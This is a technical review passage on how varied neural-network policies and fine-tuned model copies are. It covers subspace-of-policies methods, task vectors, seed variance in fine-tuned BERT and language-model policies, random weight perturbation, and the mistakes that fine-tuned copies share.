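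The line's remaining advantage of about 1,000 points over separate runs could arise because its policies vary more while being no better on average than an ordinary policy, or because they are better on average and vary little. A mean of 7,697 with a standard deviation of 2,340 would give an expected best return of about 10,410, and so would a mean of 9,900 with a standard deviation of 440. Only the first explanation would support the claim that diversity is responsible. The published tables list the best return in each set of trials but not the mean, so they are consistent with both explanations.

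Policies on a line might be better on average for two reasons. First, they all share the same two anchors, so training on the states one policy visits also changes the others. This gives every policy some practice in states it wouldn't reach by itself. Such practice made agents more robust in the handover experiments of Lan and colleagues. Second, training requires every mixture of the anchors to work, which rules out solutions that fail when the weights change slightly.

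Trying twenty policies instead of five raised the line's return by only 278. This could mean that the policies perform similarly, or that performance changes smoothly along the line and five evenly spaced points already come close to its peak.

Gaya and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, β. On Ant with K = 10, strengths of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave average returns of 3,991, 4,031 and 4,012. In a small maze, where the policy loses one point for each step before reaching the goal, strengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gave −29.9, −40.7 and −33.6. The researchers also report that the cosine term always reached 0 when β was above zero. If so, even the weakest penalty made the anchors perpendicular, and all these runs used the same angle. The runs show that the method needs little tuning, but not what the angle contributes.

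### The missing control

The missing experiment is a line trained with β = 0 and everything else unchanged. It's unclear how far apart the anchors would end up. In image classifiers, weight decay shrank the gap between anchors during training, but Gaya and colleagues list no weight decay in the settings for their policies. A line of policies might therefore keep much of its variety without any penalty.

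A newer result suggests the opposite. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that trains several adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to one model, on the same experience. In pilot runs without a diversity term, parts of the adapters became nearly parallel within two or three epochs, with pairwise cosines approaching 1. Their disagreement almost vanished, and so did the exploration bonus that depended on it. But these adapters shared a starting point and learned from identical data with an optimiser that normally applies weight decay, so a line of policies may not collapse in the same way.

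A useful control would train without the penalty and measure the final cosine and, in every test environment, the mean return of the K policies and the return of the best one. If the anchors collapsed and the advantage over separate runs disappeared, that would be good evidence that the weight differences cause the advantage. If the anchors collapsed but the advantage remained, it would have to come from something else, such as a better average policy. If the anchors stayed apart without the penalty, the experiment would show only that the penalty is unnecessary. Testing the effect of the weight differences would then require another comparison, for example with lines whose anchors are deliberately pulled together during training.

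It would also help to test a source of variety that needs no extra training. One could make K copies of an ordinary policy, add different random noise to the weights of each, and choose among them in the test environment. The noise should be as large as possible without lowering the return in training. If these copies did as well as the line, there would be little reason to train a line.

### Adding anchors for new tasks

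Continual Subspace of Policies, the successor to Line of Policies, dropped the cosine term. *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (Gaya, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which is designed for an agent that must learn a series of tasks without forgetting any of them. It keeps a subspace of policies and adds anchors only when needed.

For each new task, the method creates an anchor at the average of the existing ones and freezes all the others. It then trains the new anchor on random mixtures of the anchors to maximise the return, with no penalty on the angle between anchors. When only one anchor exists, the new one starts as a copy of it, at a cosine of 1. After training, a critic estimates the best return available with and without the new anchor. The method keeps the anchor if it improves this estimate by more than a threshold, usually 10 per cent,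 and otherwise deletes it. For each earlier task, the agent stores only the best mixture, which takes a few numbers instead of a whole network.

The experiments used sequences of altered cheetahs, ants and humanoids. The next table gives performance relative to training a separate network from scratch for each task, which scores 1.

| Robot | Performance | Average number of anchors | Tasks in the sequence |
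|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 1.27 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Ant | 1.11 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Humanoid | 1.76 | 3.4 | 4 |

Some failures don't show in the averages. The score was only 0.69 on a cheetah sequence whose last task combined the changes from the first two, and 0.60 on a sequence that alternated ordinary Ant tasks with tasks that reversed every action.

In a short version of that cheetah sequence, the agent learned to run with small feet and then in low gravity. Gaya, Doan and colleagues found that the subspace contained a policy that did well with small feet in low gravity before the agent had trained on that combination. This resembles K-shot selection succeeding in a new environment, except that the variety here came from training on different tasks. Evidently, a subspace doesn't need a cosine penalty to contain useful policies when its anchors have learned different things, but a line trained in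 one environment lacks that source of variety.

Choosing a good mixture mattered at least as much as having a varied subspace. The critic first compared many mixtures using stored experience, and the agent then tried the eight most promising for one episode each, which used 0.8 per cent of its training budget. When the researchers instead measured returns directly for many mixtures, the cheetah score rose from 1.27 to 1.88. The subspace therefore contained much better policies than the first search had found, but finding them by direct measurement took millions of extra interactions.

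*Hierarchical Subspaces of Policies for Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to agents that learn a series of goal-reaching tasks from recorded data. It also defines its family of policies as all weighted averages of a set of anchors. The 2022 paper suggests regularising the geometry of the subspace as future work, which could include a penalty of some kind.

### Organising policies by behaviour

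Another line of research compares policies by their actions instead of the distance between their weights. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (ICLR 2026) describes a way to compress policies into codes of a few numbers so that similar codes produce similar actions. An agent can then search the codes instead of the weights.

The researchers generated between 10,000 and 100,000 policies with random weights and kept the tenth whose actions differed most from those of their nearest neighbours. They trained one network, the encoder, to turn a policy's weights into a code z, and another, the decoder, to turn the code back into weights. The training loss was the average over policies and states of

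‖π_θ(s) − π_θ′(s)‖²

where θ is the original weight vector and θ′ is the decoder's version. The loss compares only actions, so the decoder may return completely different weights if they do the same thing. A loss on the weights would penalise it even for listing the hidden units in another order.

The compression can replace as many as 121,801 weights with one number. On Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, codes of three numbers preserved the best returns of the largest policies almost perfectly for reaching the goal and for driving fast. They recovered only 57 to 87 per cent of the best returns for staying high on the hill, because few of the original policies did this well and a search over codes can't be expected to find behaviour missing from the collection.

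When the agent received a new reward, searching the codes converged faster than standard algorithms in seven of eight tasks, though not always to the best policy. These tests changed the goal but not the physics, so they are not directly comparable with the tests on altered cheetahs. The search also used many more episodes than K-shot selection does.

*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that comparing actions one state at a time fails on harder tasks. The earlier method relied on a bound. Over an episode of H steps, the difference between the states that two policies visit is at most H times the largest KL divergence between their actions in any state. With 1,000 steps and a largest divergence of 0.01, the bound is 10, which allows the two policies to visit very different states.

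The new method compares the states that policies visit. It scores each random policy by

H(d) + KL(d ‖ d̄)

where d is the distribution of states the policy visits, d̄ is the average distribution for all the policies, and H here stands for entropy. A policy scores highly if it visits many states or goes where few others go. Training then makes the decoded policies, taken together, cover the same states as the original ones. Individual policies may change as long as the group still covers the same ground.

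Fraschini and colleagues tested both methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Codes based on actions gave no useful starting point for learning, while codes based on visited states let the agent compete with standard algorithms. When the task was to hop backwards, the agent did better than any policy in the original collection. In the earlier paper, decoded policies often scored above the originals on Hopper, but this was weak evidence of success because the originals had random weights and mostly performed poorly.

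Changing the robot could cause problems for the newer codes. The method estimates which states a decoded policy would visit by reweighting recorded trajectories according to how likely the policy would be to take the same actions. The physics cancels out of this calculation only because it is the same for the decoded policy and the policy that produced the trajectories. If gravity changed, a policy might visit quite different states from those that determined its code, and neighbouring codes might no longer lead to similar behaviour.

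The follow-up also uses a form of K-shot selection. Before the main search, the agent samples a small set of codes, tries the resulting policies and starts from the best one. On Mountain Car, this first choice was often so good that the agent needed little further learning. On the backward-hopping task, it sometimes led the search into a region where no small change to the code improved the return, even though better policies existed elsewhere.

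## Do models fine-tuned from the same starting weights still behave differently?

Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights can behave very differently in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover, even when their weight vectors are almost parallel. They also make many of the same mistakes. Developers build most language-model agents and many robot policies by taking a network pretrained on a large, general dataset and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task.

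### The angle after a shared start

Write the two fine-tuned weight vectors as θ₁ = s + u₁ and θ₂ = s + u₂, where s is the shared start and u₁ and u₂ are the updates. Suppose s has length 1, each update has length r, and the updates are perpendicular to s and to each other. In the dot product θ₁ · θ₂, every term except s · s is then zero, so the result is 1. By Pythagoras, each full vector has squared length 1 + r². The cosine is therefore

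cos(θ₁, θ₂) = 1 / (1 + r²)

| Length of each update, relative to the start | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60° |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 37° |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 8° |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.8° |

The updates are unrelated in every row. The high cosines come entirely from s, which both vectors contain and which holds no information about what either copy learned in fine-tuning.

If the updates have a cosine of c with each other, the formula becomes

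cos(θ₁, θ₂) = (1 + c r²) / (1 + r²)

At r = 0.01, the cosine between the full weight vectors is 1 when the updates are identical, 0.9999 when they are perpendicular and 0.9998 when they are opposite. The cosine between the updates themselves is 1, 0 and −1 in the same three cases. Subtracting the starting weights first therefore shows much more clearly whether fine-tuning moved two copies in similar directions.

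A shared start also reduces the problem of unit order, because each hidden unit begins with the same role in both copies and a small update is unlikely to make two units swap roles. Weight decay can still inflate c, because it pulls both copies towards zero and so adds the same component to both updates. If this component makes up a fifth of each update's squared length, c is 0.2 even when the rest of one update is unrelated to the rest of the other.

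### What task vectors measure

Researchers usually call the update a task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) define in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text, on eight tasks, including reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs. Most pairs of task vectors were close to perpendicular. Cosine similarity was highest between similar tasks, such as the digit-recognition tasks. These comparisons are between different tasks, so they don't show how similar the updates are for the same task with different seeds.

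Ilharco and colleagues also tested moving the pretrained weights along a task vector, in the opposite direction, or along a random vector of the same length. They did this with the CLIP tasks and with GPT-2 Large, a language model they fine-tuned on toxic comments. The table gives results for the largest CLIP network they used, averaged over the eight tasks, and for GPT-2.

| Change to the pretrained weights | CLIP, accuracy on the task | CLIP, accuracy on ImageNet | GPT-2, toxic outputs |
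|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% |
| Add the task vector | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% |
| Subtract the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Add a random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% |

Steps of equal length that are perpendicular to the weight vector all turn it by the same angle, but their effects here range from a large gain to almost nothing to a large loss. The angle from the starting weights therefore measures how far a model has moved but can't be used on its own to predict the effect of the move.

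The direction of a weight change matters so much because many small changes can either add up or cancel out. Suppose a network computes a score by adding up 1,000 signals of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.05. If training raises every weight by 0.001, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If each weight instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. In both cases r = 0.02 and the cosine with the original weights is 0.9998. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the angle is tiny, if the small changes add up, and training favours changes that do.

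Task vectors for different tasks also combine well. Adding two of them to CLIP gave a single network with 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned networks, and the best network made from all eight task vectors reached 91.2 per cent. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) points out that the original experiments mostly covered nearly perpendicular tasks, and finds that results depend heavily on how closely the tasks are related. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

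Task-vector arithmetic normally requires models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) tries to move a task vector between networks with different pretraining, and has to transform the vector first to fit the new network. Shared starting weights mostly avoid this alignment problem.

### One hundred copies of BERT

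The classic evidence that fine-tuned copies can differ comes from the language model BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. Fine-tuning lasted three passes through the data, which normally changes BERT's weights only slightly, so the copies' weight vectors were probably close to parallel.

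On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The shortcut evidently lowers MNLI accuracy very little, since copies that relied on it scored about as well there as copies that didn't.

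Performance was fairly consistent across the copies on five of the six main HANS categories. Someone who tested only those five could have concluded that the seed hardly matters.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 copies by whether low-loss paths connected them. The groups almost exactly matched the split between copies that used sentence structure and copies that treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Copies fine-tuned from the same starting weights can therefore end up in different low-loss regions, and in this case the regions corresponded to a difference in strategy that didn't show up in the MNLI scores.

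Many smaller differences between fine-tuned copies are noise. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller version, real differences between runs made up only about 7 per cent of the variance in error rate. The runs in the top 15 per cent on one set of questions were just 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger, less stable version, real differences made up about 86 per cent of the variance.

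### Three runs of one objective

Language models trained with reinforcement learning can vary just as much between runs. The policies in *Why2Speak* all start from Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They write out their reasoning before deciding when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. In the study, Mendi and Bent asked whether the content of this reasoning affects the decision.

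They cut the reasoning off halfway in one test and replaced it with neutral filler of the same length in another. They then counted how often each change altered the decision:

dependence gap = share of decisions altered by filler − share altered by cutting off

The untrained policy's gap was 0.403 − 0.277 = 0.126. A positive gap means the first half of the real reasoning did more to preserve the decision than filler did.

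The researchers then trained policies with two rewards. One was for correct decisions only, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. The first row of the table contains the three scores mentioned at the start, which change sign between seeds.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
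| With a bonus for dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The bonus appears to raise the gap by 0.18 if we compare only the second seeds, but to lower it by about 0.05 if we compare only the third. Across all six runs, the means differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054, so the bonus may have had no effect.

Each of these gaps was statistically significant on its own. But the tests treat the evaluated decisions as the sample, so they show only that a particular trained policy has a gap and can't be used to predict what the next training run would produce.

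The variation probably arises partly because a reward for correct decisions doesn't specify how the policy should reach them. The training method, GRPO, may also contribute. It compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, and if they all earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. At first this happened with about 15 of every 16 prompts, so a run learned from only a few of the prompts it saw, and which ones depended partly on chance.

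These policies were probably almost exactly parallel. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds to each layer the product of two thin matrices, B and A. B usually starts at zero. With a learning rate of 0.00002, 150 ordinary training steps can move its entries by about 0.003 at most. If A's entries have a typical size of 0.009, a common default for layers this wide, then the settings in *Why2Speak* (16 products per weight and a multiplier of 2) change each weight by up to about

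2 × √16 × 0.003 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0002

If the original weights have a typical size of 0.02, r is at most about 0.01 and the cosine between two policies' weights is about 0.9999. This estimate uses typical values that the paper doesn't report, but even if r were several times larger, the two sets of weights would still be within a few degrees of each other.

### Robot policies with a pretrained start

Fine-tuned robot policies have given mixed results. The four SmolVLA copies that differed so much in how often they failed to start moving all came from one pretrained network. Cowling also fine-tuned π0.5, a robot policy with 4.1 billion weights that was pretrained on a large dataset from many robots. For each amount of fine-tuning data, Cowling compared three π0.5 models and found no detectable difference in their success rates. The arm started moving in all 200 episodes.

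Only about a tenth of π0.5's weights changed during fine-tuning, because the part that processes images and language stayed frozen. The same part was frozen in SmolVLA, so freezing alone can't explain why π0.5's copies were more alike. Three models per amount of data, from only two seeds, are also too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The choice of which weights to train affected success much more than the seed did. Training all of π0.5's action-producing part gave 130 successes in 200 episodes, while training LoRA adapters that made up 0.07 per cent of the model gave 4 in 110. When Cowling raised the learning rate tenfold for one LoRA model, its score rose from 0 to 5 out of 10, so the original updates may have been too small. A very small angle may mean that a model has hardly learned the task or that it has learned it with an efficient set of changes, and testing its behaviour is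 the only way to find out which.

### Random changes to pretrained weights

Adding random noise to a pretrained network's weights can produce varied copies without further training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) did this to Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They drew the noise for each weight separately from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005. The next table shows how many of 500 noisy copies did at least as well as the original on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on Countdown, which asks for a calculation that uses given numbers to reach a target.

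| Model size | Copies at least as good on GSM8K | Copies at least as good on Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 0% | 8% |
| 32 billion weights | 64% | 60% |

In the largest model, then, a random change was more likely to leave performance equal or better than to harm it. To find out whether the same copies improved at everything, Gan and Isola ranked them on seven tasks in maths, programming, chemistry and story ordering. They then computed

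D = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on two tasks

D is 0 if the best copy on one task is also the best on all the others, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't help predict its rank on another. D rose steadily with model size. In larger models, copies that improved on one task often got worse on others, so they were specialists rather than better all-round models.

Measurement noise also pushes D towards 1, which makes it a weaker measure of specialisation. If all copies were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, their ranks on different tasks would be unrelated. Noise affects D most when the copies' true scores are close together. But Gan and Isola, using a method they call RandOpt, found that copies chosen on one set of questions also do better on new ones, which luck can't explain.

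RandOpt makes 5,000 noisy copies, scores each on 200 examples of a task, keeps the best 50 and answers each new question by a vote among them. It is like K-shot selection with a very large K, except that it keeps a group of models instead of one. The noise was smaller here, between 0.001 and 0.003. The table shows accuracy on Countdown.

| Model | Original | Original, majority of many answers | GRPO, one answer | RandOpt, 50 copies |
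|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.7% | 30.8% | 27.5% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 12.8% | 32.6% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8% | 25.6% | 10.0% | 63.6% |

Voting accounts for part of RandOpt's lead over GRPO, since voting also improves the results of models trained by other methods. Still, the best single noisy copy did substantially better than the original model. RandOpt gave little benefit on the smallest Qwen model and none on a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights.

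Some of the variety is superficial, because a copy can count as a maths specialist largely by putting its answers in the right format. Gan and Isola divided the 3-billion-parameter model's gains on GSM8K by cause. Nineteen percentage points came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in a format that the marking program rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions that the original had got wrong.

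### Why noise produces specialists

A small experiment in the same study suggests that varied pretraining is essential for copies of a network to behave differently. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves, then made copies with random noise added to the weights. When the network had learned from many kinds of curve, including waves, lines and steps, the copies continued a straight line in many different ways, and some were close to correct. When it had learned only from lines, nearly all the copies continued the line in the same way. Adding noise to an untrained network hardly changed its output.

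A network with varied pretraining probably gives similar scores to several possible responses to an input. In the earlier example of a score with 1,000 signals of size 1, independent noise of 0.005 on each weight shifts the score by about 0.16 and the difference between two such scores by about 0.22. This noise reverses the order of the two leading responses in almost half of all copies if their scores are 0.01 apart, but almost never if they are 1 apart. Noise can therefore change a network's choices when the leading scores are close without changing them when the scores are far apart, which would explain how a copy can become a specialist without losing its general ability.

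The angle between these copies depends on the size of the original weights, which Gan and Isola don't report. If a typical weight is 0.05, noise of 0.005 gives r = 0.1 and puts two copies about 8 degrees apart. If a typical weight is 0.02, the same noise puts them about 20 degrees apart. The weaker noise in RandOpt would put them at most 5 degrees apart in the first case and at most 12 degrees apart in the second.

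Subtracting the starting weights doesn't help us tell whether two copies specialise in the same task or in different ones. It leaves two random noise vectors with 3 billion entries each, and their cosine is typically about 0.00002 in either case.

Adding noise to the small control policies discussed earlier would probably produce less variety than adding it to a large language model. A policy trained only to make one cheetah run has more in common with the network that learned only lines. Fort and colleagues similarly found that randomly changed image classifiers stayed similar to the original and tended to lose accuracy.

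### Shared mistakes

Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights are also wrong on the same examples far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models disagreed on 6.9 per cent of MNLI sentence pairs. According to the formula given earlier, two models with 84 per cent accuracy and three possible answers would disagree on about 28 per cent if their mistakes were independent.

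All 100 copies got the same 526 of 9,815 pairs wrong, which is 5.4 per cent of the pairs and about a third of a typical copy's mistakes. Some of these pairs are arguably mislabelled in the dataset, so the copies may have been right. Others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. Every copy got another 6,526 pairs right.

The voting results in Gan and Isola's experiments also suggest shared mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.6 per cent, and a vote among 50 selected copies scored 68.7 per cent. If 50 copies were each right 60 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, more than half of them would be right on about 90 per cent of the problems. The actual gain was much smaller, so most of the copies must have failed on many of the same problems.

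Some questions are hard for any model, so neither result shows that shared pretraining causes the overlap in mistakes. Fort and colleagues found that even image classifiers trained from separate random starts shared more mistakes than expected by chance. A direct test would be to fine-tune one group of models from a single pretrained network and another from several networks pretrained with different seeds. If models in the first group disagreed less at the same accuracy, the shared start would be a likely cause.

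K-shot selection can't correct mistakes that all the fine-tuned copies share. Someone who tried all 100 BERTs on the subject-object swaps could replace a copy that was always wrong with one that was right two-thirds of the time. But switching copies wouldn't help on the 526 pairs that every copy got wrong.
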